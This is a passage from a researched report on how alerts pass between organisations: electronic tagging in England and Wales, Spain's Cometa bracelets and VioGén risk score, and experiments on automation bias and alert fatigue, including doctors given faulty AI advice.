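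Some of the officials the auditors interviewed had expected the police or probation service to act on a breach immediately, but neither the ministry nor its agency has defined how fast the response should be. The ministry's 2022 strategy promised a more responsive system but gave no response time. Police forces have a four-step procedure (receive the information, assess it, decide, and update Serco) but no time limit for it. One of the few fixed periods in the probation service is five days, after which administrators must prompt an officer who has recorded no outcome. If those five days start when the breach pack arrives, a breach could be a week old before anyone checks whether the officer has dealt with it, even if every organisation has followed its rules.

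A pack that arrives after two days is soon enough for a probation officer who wants to discuss a pattern of missed curfews at the next appointment, but too late to stop a man who is walking towards his former partner's house. The system seems to have been built for routine follow-up, while the public, and apparently some of the officials who work in it, assume that it allows immediate intervention.

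### A target for visits, not tags

One of the 14 performance targets in Serco's contract covers fitting tags to adults. In 95% of cases, Serco must make the required number of attempts, usually two, by midnight on the day after it receives the order. The target does not require an attempt to succeed. Serco met the target in February 2026. After two attempts, it had fitted a tag to 62% of the people it visited.

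Of every 100 people visited, 38 still had no tag. Some had been out or had refused, and in other cases the address on the order was wrong or the order had come late. Serco controls only some of these causes, and it could reasonably object to losing money when a court mistyped an address. Counting attempts is therefore a fairly reasonable way to judge Serco, but a poor way to judge whether the public is protected. Nobody routinely measured that until May 2026, when the prison and probation service began regularly reporting how many people got a tag within the standard attempts.

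The target may also have weakened Serco's reason to improve the things it does control. A visit counts whether or not the officer comes when the person is likely to be at home. A system to plan officers' routes and remind people of their appointments was due in March 2026, but Serco postponed it to July. The success rate rose from 45% in 2025 to 62% in early 2026, although the National Audit Office warns that the two periods are not directly comparable. Fitting tags in prison before release would make the visit unnecessary. Six prisons have tried it, and a national rollout planned for September 2026 has been delayed to January 2027.

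A person whom Serco never managed to tag produces no alerts at the monitoring centre, just like a person who obeys every condition. Reviewers cannot catch this kind of missed alert because nothing reaches them. In March 2026 the prison and probation service was going through about 8,900 cases in which someone had an active order but no recorded tag, around 24% of everyone who was supposed to wear one. Some of these were orders that staff had forgotten to close, so the true number of untagged people was lower. But the 8,900 left out people whose tags had been disconnected for two weeks or more, for example because they had stopped charging them.

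The service told the auditors that it checks serious new offences for links to tagging failures and had not found an increase in offences with such a link. This is some reassurance, but the service could not reliably say who was unmonitored, for how long, or whether they reoffended. It therefore could not compare their reoffending rate with that of people whose tags worked.

In October 2026 the probation and police inspectorates published *Electronic monitoring in practice* (Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates), a joint study of how the two services use tags. Its findings on fitting, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late*, were similar to the auditors'. Inspectors examined 180 cases and judged that 55% of location and curfew tags had been fitted promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks, and in nearly one case in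 ten nobody had assigned any equipment even five months after monitoring should have begun. The inspectors also noted that Serco could meet its targets just by attempting to fit tags. They had reported some of the same weaknesses in 2022.

A sample of 180 cannot give precise national rates, but the inspectors followed individual cases and saw how long people went without a tag, which the contract data do not show. Serco replied that it tries to fit a device for everyone who must wear one and reports failed visits to the authorities. Its contract has a separate target for reporting failed visits, and Serco has met the 95% level every month since December 2025, so it usually passes the problem on as it should. Responsibility for dealing with the untagged person then moves to another organisation, such as the probation service or a court, which has no target for acting on the report.

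EconoTimes also relays a case from The Guardian about a woman named Michelle. She said that her former partner, who had punched her and later threatened her with a knife, left prison on 15 October without the satellite tag that a police liaison officer had told her he would have. She and her four children had moved into a caravan. The police had promised her tagging that a second organisation had to order and a third had to carry out.

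### Who answered for the delays

Serco replaced Capita as the contractor in May 2024. The number of overdue visits to fit, check or remove tags rose from 1,200 that month to 7,000 in October, just after the government began releasing thousands of prisoners early. The backlog fell below 400, which the prison and probation service considers tolerable, by November. But the move to new equipment and software took until October 2025, 11 months longer than planned.

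Each organisation gave the auditors an explanation, and each explanation was partly about somebody else:

- The prison and probation service mainly blamed Serco, which it said was unprepared and had underestimated how complex the change would be. It admitted that its own requirements had sometimes been unclear.
- Serco agreed that it had underestimated the complexity and had introduced a new IT system before it fully understood the work. It also pointed to the 1,200 overdue visits it had inherited, high staff sickness and delays caused by others.
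- Allied, whose system became less reliable in late 2025, said this was partly because Serco's delays had forced it to take staff off their normal work.

These accounts do not really contradict one another. On paper, somebody was in charge of the contractors. Serco's contract made it the "service integrator", with the main responsibility for managing how the parts depended on each other, while the ministry and its agency kept overall accountability.

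For more than a year, though, the ministry and its agency had limited means to penalise Serco. Because the changeover was so large, they had agreed to judge Serco formally on only four measures from August 2024, instead of 14. The four did not cover timely attempts to fit tags or breach notifications. Officials tracked the other measures informally, and saw that in most months Serco sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time that the full contract would later require. In Bovens's terms, the forum knew about the failure and could ask for an explanation, but the consequences depended on other measures.

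This changed in November 2025, when all 14 measures came into force, with lower targets at first. By then Serco had replaced some of its senior managers and was checking its performance data several times a day. In March 2026 it met every target. The prison and probation service said it had charged both companies the maximum penalties the contracts allowed for their recorded performance. The ministry has agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract, for delays outside the company's control and for work the contract did not cover.

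The improvement is good evidence that contract targets improve the link they measure. But Serco was meeting all its targets at a time when more than a third of the people it visited had no tag after two attempts and nobody knew what became of most breach packs. Most of the later links in tagging have no target, unlike the five handoffs in the earlier calculation, which each had one.

Police forces and courts are independent of the ministry, and few people would want a contract manager to set quotas for how judges treat bail breaches. Police complained to the auditors that courts often release people on the same conditions after a breach. The auditors could not check this, because neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyses the outcomes. If the police are right, an officer has less reason to spend a shift finding someone who has broken a curfew, and the alert loses its value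 once the case reaches court. A judge sees one defendant at a time, and may have good grounds for each decision but never learn of their combined effect.

The National Audit Office concluded that no single organisation is accountable for how the whole system performs. The prison and probation service is creating a "single service owner", but this owner will have no authority over the police, the courts service or the judges. Existing meetings between organisations often depend on goodwill, and many front-line staff did not know how to report a problem in someone else's part of the chain. Serco often corrects mistakes in orders from the courts and the prison and probation service, so the tag gets fitted but those who made the mistakes do not hear about them.

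The auditors recommended a senior forum of all the organisations, with a clear mandate to agree who is responsible for what and to monitor a common set of measures. This forum would be closer to a management board than to a court or an ombudsman. It could find the weak handoffs but might be less willing to press one of its own members about them, and it would still have to respect the independence of the judges. The joint inspectors made 30 recommendations, which, according to EconoTimes, went to the ministry, the prison and probation service, chief constables and the police's national lead on tagging. That list does not include the courts, where many faulty orders begin.

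### Enforcing fewer breaches

The number of alerts is likely to grow. Under the Sentencing Act 2026 many prisoners leave prison earlier, usually with a tag, and the ministry expected up to 22,000 more people to need one each year from 2027. It estimated that police would have to handle about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, not all involving tags. Police forces told the auditors they had received no extra money for this.

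Under a pilot that runs until spring 2027, London's Metropolitan Police will not act on curfew breaches or flat tag batteries that last less than an hour, unless officers consider the wearer a particular risk to the public (Black Country Radio, *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, a Sky News report from October 2026). Officers will still review each notification, and domestic abusers and other high-risk offenders remain a priority. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said his officers handle more than 100 tag breaches a day. The force expects the pilot to cut the number that need police action by more than 15%.

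There is a good case for the change. If nearly half of recorded outcomes are "no further action", officers are already spending time on breaches that result in no action, and the auditors had suggested dealing with alerts according to risk. Probation and police staff had also told the auditors that they often lacked the capacity to respond promptly, so somebody was already choosing which breaches to neglect, perhaps only by the order in which they arrived. Now that a named force has made the choice and published it, a mayor, an inspector or a victim can more easily ask the force to justify the result.

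The weakness of the one-hour limit is that a short breach can still be dangerous, since a man can reach a woman who lives a few streets away in ten minutes. The exception for high-risk wearers is supposed to cover this, but it works only if the officer who reads the notification can see who is high-risk. The officers who ranked Kelly Wilkinson's complaint in Queensland apparently could not. The Metropolitan Police may have better arrangements, but Black Country Radio does not describe how officers will learn which wearers are high-risk, and the pilot's safety depends largely on that.

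The threshold also comes late in the chain. By the time an officer decides not to act on a 40-minute absence, Serco's staff have reviewed the alert and sent a notification, and the police have read it. Filtering out the same breaches at the monitoring centre would save that work, but a private company would then decide which breaches of a court's order to keep from the police. The prison and probation service is looking for ways to remove unnecessary notifications. One idea is a system that would warn the wearer of a breach almost at once, so that someone who has stepped just beyond the garden could go back inside. Its development was on hold in the spring of 2026.

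### Spain's paired bracelets

Some alerts need a response before a breach pack can be prepared. The prison and probation service in England and Wales is in the early stages of piloting a device that a victim would carry, linked to the offender's tag. An alert would sound if the offender came within a set distance. Spain already has such a system, Cometa, which is used to enforce protective orders in cases of violence against women. (It is separate from VioGén, the Spanish police's risk score for domestic violence.) The man wears a bracelet and the woman carries a device, so the forbidden area moves with her instead of being fixed to an address.

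The equipment warns people when the man is close and records where he was, and either function can fail without the other. A court may need the record months later, because approaching the woman breaches the order, which is a crime that prosecutors have to prove.

In 2024, while the Spanish system was passing from one contractor to another, courts that asked for past location data could not get it for a time. Spanish prosecutors said in their annual report, published in September 2025, that without the data judges had shelved cases against men accused of breaching their orders. The news frightened women who relied on the bracelets, and on 18 September the prosecution service's unit on violence against women issued a clarification, the Fiscalía General del Estado's *Aclaraciones de la Fiscalía sobre los dispositivos de control a agresores* (2025).

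The unit said that the devices had worked and that victims had been protected at all times. The problem came from moving data between systems, lasted for a limited period, and was over by the end of 2024. Prosecutors had noticed it at once and told the government's office against gender violence. Most of the affected cases were later corrected, because the dismissals had been provisional and courts reopened them once the data was available again. The unit added that these cases concerned only the breach of the order, not the violence that had led to the bracelet, and that a report from Cometa's technicians is not always the only evidence.

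Spain's equality ministry, which is responsible for the system, gave a similar account, saying that the data had never been lost and that the victims had stayed protected.

The annual report and the clarification are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. A bracelet can raise an alarm even if the new contractor cannot yet read the format of the file that proves where the man was on an earlier date. It may even be true that no data were ever lost. But a judge who had to decide a case that month could not use data that nobody could produce, and the prosecutors themselves wrote of reopening cases once the data had been "recovered".

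The Fiscalía General del Estado's reassurance goes further than its evidence in two ways. It said that "most" cases were resolved, but didn't give the number of resolved or unresolved cases. It also reasoned that victims were protected because the devices worked, but protection depends too on whether staff pass on the alert, whether police arrive, and whether a man who ignores the order expects to be punished. If a court shelves his case for lack of data, he may well stop expecting punishment, even if a prosecutor reopens the case later. None of this proves that any woman came to harm because of the missing records, but the clarification doesn't contain the evidence to rule it out.

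The failure in Spain also differed from most of the cases so far, in which an alert went astray as it moved from one organisation to the next. In Spain the old contractor had to hand its records to the new one, and the courts, which depended on those records, were not a party to the transfer. A similar problem in England and Wales had less serious effects. Serco ran its predecessor's systems beside its own, the figures became inconsistent, and the prison and probation service stopped publishing its official tagging statistics for about a year from June 2024, the period in which the backlog peaked.

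Cometa had an outage in November 2025, less than two months after the prosecutors had said that the year had passed without incident. An outage can be more dangerous than missing records because it can affect live alerts. Spain's remedies have been a penalty and a new contract, which can make a contractor more careful but do nothing for the cases that courts had already shelved. A new contract can also recreate the original problem, because the records have to move again if the contractor changes. One safeguard would be to keep the outgoing company responsible for answering courts' requests until its successor has shown, with real requests, that it can retrieve the old data.

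## Experiments on how people treat machine alerts

The tagging records from England and Wales show that few alerts lead to a recorded response, but they don't show why. An officer who closes an alert may have judged it correctly, trusted somebody else's check, or stopped reading alerts closely. Psychologists can separate these explanations in experiments, where they know which alerts are true and can change one thing at a time. Most of their participants have been students, pilots and doctors, not police officers or school staff.

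### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's alert or advice without checking other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had a monitoring aid that signaled when to press.

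The experimenters deliberately made the aid fail to announce six of the 100 events and give a wrong instruction about another six. They told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

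Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right than the others on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on more than one event in five would have caused more errors than it prevented. But the students might have trusted a worse aid less, since those who thought this one gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

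The students who made the most errors also tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". This belief correlated with missing events (0.44) and with following wrong instructions (0.66). The study had about 40 students, who filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so it can't show whether the belief caused the errors.

In another study, of why people follow wrong instructions, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly trusted whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that students in the flight task had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and dismissed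 them.

If this holds outside the laboratory, it matters where an organisation puts contrary evidence. A police officer may judge an alert fairly well when the facts against it are shown alongside, but may never look for those facts if they are in another agency's database.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

The cockpit aid used no AI, but recent trials have found similar errors among doctors who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors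 in three of the six recommendations.

Three assessors scored the reasoning without knowing which doctors had received the errors. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

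The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't mean doctors will catch more of those that remain. In the cockpit study, the students who thought the aid was rarely wrong followed its mistakes most often.

Experience protected doctors from being misled by AI in one study of breast imaging but much less in another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or was made to contradict it. The trainees recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical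 reasoning, reports the results of the other study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 real mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
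| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Two differences between the studies might explain why advanced trainees resisted wrong advice better than very experienced radiologists did. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Their readers also had to find the evidence in an image, while the trainees read a description of what the scans showed. The trainees had the contrary evidence in front of them, much like Skitka's students with the two engines. But there were only ten advanced trainees, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

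Early-stage trainees did particularly badly when the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low risk estimate. They recommended the right next step in 48% of these cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. In an alert chain, a falsely reassuring score can do as much harm as no alert, because the next person may see it as a reason to stop looking.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They apparently had trouble telling good advice from bad, rather than simply trusting machines too much, and a warning to be more sceptical would not fix that.

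Making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's may help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared participants' readings of X-ray images before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much less here than in the mammogram study, but the tasks and the AI feedback also differed, so judging first may not be the reason.

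### Whether a second checker helps

Many organisations respond to a missed alert by adding another reviewer. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom did the flight task alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the "pilot" pressed all the buttons and the "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems.

The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Overall, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check every one. Students who had learned about the two errors in advance followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because it is easier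 to double-check an alert than to keep looking for dangers without one.

The pairs may have failed because of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two experiments in which people had to cross-check an automated system while doing other work. Those who shared the job with a partner, and expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people who worked alone. Two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

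A drop of 25% is enough to make a second reviewer harmful in some cases. If one reviewer working alone catches 95 of 100 dangers, and each of two reviewers catches 25% fewer, or about 71, the two together find only about 92, even if their misses are independent. However, if the lone reviewer catches only 60, two reviewers who catch 45 each will together find about 70. A second checker is therefore more likely to help where the first is poor, but a cautious organisation may add one elsewhere. The drop will vary between workplaces, and Cymek's figure may not apply to a police control room.

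Like people who check the same thing side by side, institutions that check an alert one after another have a reason to put in less effort. A school that knows the software company's staff have read a message may read it less closely, and the police may assume that the school would not have called them over a joke. Child Protection staff made a similar assumption about the police in Noeline Dalzell's case.

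### Whether it helps to answer for the result

Cymek's feedback condition suggests that people check more carefully when someone will review their individual work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had tested a similar idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by making some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for their work.

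A smaller experiment found that accountability helped when the machine was unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

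Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible for a flight, or don't, and an experimenter's instruction changes little. Careful pilots may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, so the feeling itself may not reduce errors.

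The effect of accountability probably depends heavily on what people are accountable for. The students in the 2000 experiment were accountable for accuracy or for the whole task, but organisations often measure something easier. Serco's target for fitting tags counted attempts, and a reviewer whose manager counts alerts closed per hour has a reason to read each one faster. The experiments don't show that accountability for measures like these reduces errors.

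Accountability in these studies was also much simpler than in Bovens's definition. The person who would judge the students was in the building, knew the correct response to every event, and could question them straight afterwards. At a software company, the reviewer and the manager who assesses the reviewer may never learn whether an alert was true. A coroner may question them only years later, after a death. Reproducing the experimental condition would require the last organisation in the chain to report back routinely and the reviewer's employer to use what it learned.

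### Whether false alerts hide true ones

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when false alerts lead someone to ignore a true one. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If three alarms in four were false, they ignored about three in four.

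A reviewer who behaved this way in the worked example at the start, where only 9% of alerts are true, would respond to 9% of alerts. If they couldn't tell the alerts apart, they would respond to only about 9 of the 95 true ones. Real reviewers should do better, because they can usually read the message or look up the person behind an alert. The risk of missing true alerts is greatest when an alert arrives with little detail, like the early tag notifications that police in England and Wales said they couldn't act on.

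Air traffic controllers have plenty of other information, and frequent false alerts do not seem to make them disregard true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 warnings from live operations that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the warnings were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more of them unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers were already watching the traffic and often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded, so they used the alert as a backup. A police officer often learns of a danger only from the alert.

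Hospital doctors receive many alerts about drug doses, allergies and overdue tests, and routinely dismiss most of them. This is usually attributed to "alert fatigue", though a doctor who dismisses nine alerts in ten may be right each time. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The total amount of work made no clear difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to a new alert over time. They therefore seem to dismiss reminders less because of general tiredness than because they receive several at once, many of which they have seen before. The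 study was not an experiment, and patients who set off many reminders may differ from the rest.

Clinicians can also neglect good alerts from current AI systems. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. For about half of them, GPT-4o read the patient's notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern.

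A panel of experienced family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Officers must have followed the advice at least partly in at least 484 of those cases, so an auditor who counted only accepted and rejected alerts would have missed most of the unjustified decisions.

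The trial didn't vary how often alerts appeared, so it can't show that alert fatigue was the cause. Officers could ignore the signal, and the researchers had added no incentive to use it. Patients came to no measurable harm, since treatment failed in about 2% of cases with or without the AI. The AI improved the officers' written records and treatment plans.

Alerts can save lives when someone acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. An AI system analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the responsible physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the system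 had rated as high-risk. Each alert went straight to a named doctor who could treat the patient. The trial didn't compare this with a longer chain, but few of the alerts in the earlier cases went straight to someone with both the duty and the power to act.

### Officials and the rules that rely on them

Public officials don't always defer to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also found that people were more likely to accept a negative prediction about someone when it matched a stereotype about that person's ethnic group, whether the prediction came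 from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show the same selective pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that discriminated against them. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to this danger, so the result doesn't establish how officials usually behave.

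These findings conflict with the cockpit studies less than they may seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, while Skitka asked whether people look for other evidence when a machine is monitoring for them. A person can trust both kinds of adviser equally and check neither. Selective following is also hard to detect from the outside. Police officers who reject 20% of alerts may appear to use good judgement, even if they mostly reject alerts about people who resemble them. Acceptance rates alone, including the very high ones among Spanish police who use a computerised risk score, can't show whether officers are judging well.

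Many governments nonetheless rely on a human reviewer as their main protection against faulty algorithms, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by letting an agency adopt a bad algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. If the algorithm causes harm, both the agency and the vendor can say that a person made the decision. UnitedHealth responded to the lawsuit over its prediction tool by saying that human reviewers made every coverage decision, which would be an example of this defence if the families' allegations are right.

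Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers.

His claim about human ability is a little too strong for the experimental evidence. Advanced trainees in the breast imaging study resisted nearly all the wrong estimates, and even the cockpit students rejected about a third of the wrong instructions, which an automatic system would have carried out. But reviewers' success ranged from about 20% to 90% depending on their experience and what they could see, which strengthens the case for his remedy. A rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the process guarantees very little, and an agency would have to test its own reviewers with its own alerts to know how much protection they give. Tech Policy Press' *AI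 efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* also raises the worry that oversight can become a formality, using the phrase "procedural theater".

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an article on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which of a system's outputs reach the reviewers. Even a good reviewer can check only those outputs. The article's evidence comes from one task and one model and includes no observations of reviewers, but the point applies to any chain that filters outputs before review.

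### What happens between organisations

No published experiment appears to have passed an alert from one organisation to another and measured what happened to it. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students came closest, but the two students in each pair shared a screen, a task and an experimenter. By contrast, a police officer who receives an alert from a school usually can't see the software company's evidence, doesn't know how carefully the company's staff check alerts, and works for a different employer.

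It is hard to predict in which direction these differences would change the results. Officers might be more sceptical of an alert from a private company than of one from their own colleagues, or they might trust it more because they assume that two organisations have already examined it. Organisations also have different incentives from students in a flight simulator, who could not protect themselves by passing a decision to someone else. A school that keeps an alert to itself may have to explain that decision after an attack, but if it forwards a false alert, the police and the pupil bear most of the consequences.

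Real dangers are also much rarer than the events in most experiments. The students in the cockpit experiment faced 100 events in just over an hour. Someone who reviews messages from schools may go months without seeing a real threat, and few experiments last long enough to show how that affects attention.

Researchers could test some of this in working chains. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A software company, a school district and a police force could agree to run a similar test with invented alerts. They could tell some recipients that the sender's staff had checked the alert and tell others nothing, or report outcomes back to only half of the reviewers. The test would have to stop before anyone acted on an invented alert, so that no officer visited a real pupil's home, and so it would not cover the last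 step of the chain.

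## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, a system run by the Interior Ministry, to rate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. Police use the rating to decide how much protection to give the woman, and they send it to the judge who may grant her a protective order. The judge therefore relies on another institution's assessment.

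The National Police, the Guardia Civil (a national force with military status) and hundreds of local forces use VioGén throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, reported 111,166 active cases in September 2026.

### From the interview to the judge

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and then answers 35 yes-or-no questions on a form. The questions include whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have got worse in the past six months, and whether she has told him she is leaving. Molina Sánchez (2026) explains in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* that officers should draw the answers from the woman's account and check them against other sources, such as witnesses, medical reports and criminal records. They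 aren't supposed to read the questions out to her.

A formula then combines the answers into one of five risk levels, giving more weight to those that studies have linked most closely to repeat violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, called it a "simple algorithm" in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The ministry publishes the questions but not the weights, so García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, could not tell whether any part of the system learns from data. Officials were still exploring how to add AI in 2024, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*.

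Each level carries its own protection and a deadline for assessing the woman again. The deadlines below come from the ministry's 2019 protocol.

| Level | Next assessment within | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 90 days | Information about her rights, safety advice and emergency numbers |
| Low | 60 days | Mostly follow-up calls |
| Medium | 30 days | Follow-up by a named officer |
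| High | 7 days | Patrols near her home, checks on the man's movements, sometimes an escort |
| Extreme | 72 hours | Police protection day and night |

Officers can raise the risk rating if they give a short reason. They send the form and the rating to the prosecutor and the judge, but the judge does not have to follow the rating. To grant a protective order, the judge needs evidence of a crime and an objective risk to the woman, and the rating is relevant only to the risk.

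### What a low rating means

According to ministry figures reported by The New York Times, 14% of women rated low risk later reported that the man had harmed them again, as did 8% of those rated negligible. In 2024, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were in the lower part of the scale. At those rates, between about 6,000 and 11,000 of these women would report being harmed again. A judge who sees the word "low" without the percentage could easily assume the danger is much smaller.

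López Ossorio and his colleagues measured VioGén's accuracy in 2017 using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a woman whose partner attacked her again as being at higher risk than a woman whose partner did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. VioGén's AUC was between 0.658 and 0.8, so it would rank about 66 to 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly. That is useful for deciding whom to visit first, but it leaves many errors in individual cases.

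Killings are much rarer than repeat attacks, and harder to predict. Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. VioGén had rated 247 of them. The other 743, three-quarters of the total, had no rating because nobody had reported their cases to the police.

The ministry would not release the ratings of the 247. The New York Times found the ratings of 98 of them in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 (56%) were negligible or low. Some writers have since combined the two totals, including Sanz Gallardo, who repeats in *AI that suggests solutions* a claim that 55 of the 247 women had a low or negligible rating. That would be 22%, and it assumes that every unknown rating was above low. The real number could be from 55 to 204.

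The 56% figure makes the score look worse than it is. If 83% of all cases have low or negligible ratings, a score unrelated to killings would give those ratings to about 83% of the women killed. On these figures, a partner killed about 8 in every 10,000 women rated medium or above, compared with 2 in 10,000 of the rest. This is a rough estimate, because the 83% describes active cases in 2024 while the 98 killings go back to 2010. Police also lower many ratings over time, which makes the contrast look larger, and they protect women with high ratings better, which makes it look smaller.

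The ministry also objects to judging VioGén by these deaths, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and some were committed by a man other than the partner police had assessed.

The ministry built the original score to predict any new attack. In 2019 it added a second calculation for the risk of a killing, based on a four-year study of how those cases differ from others. The new calculation can automatically raise a woman's risk level and mark her case for the judge as one "of special relevance". According to López Ossorio, the change increased the number of extreme ratings and nearly doubled the number of high ones.

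### Stefany González Escarramán

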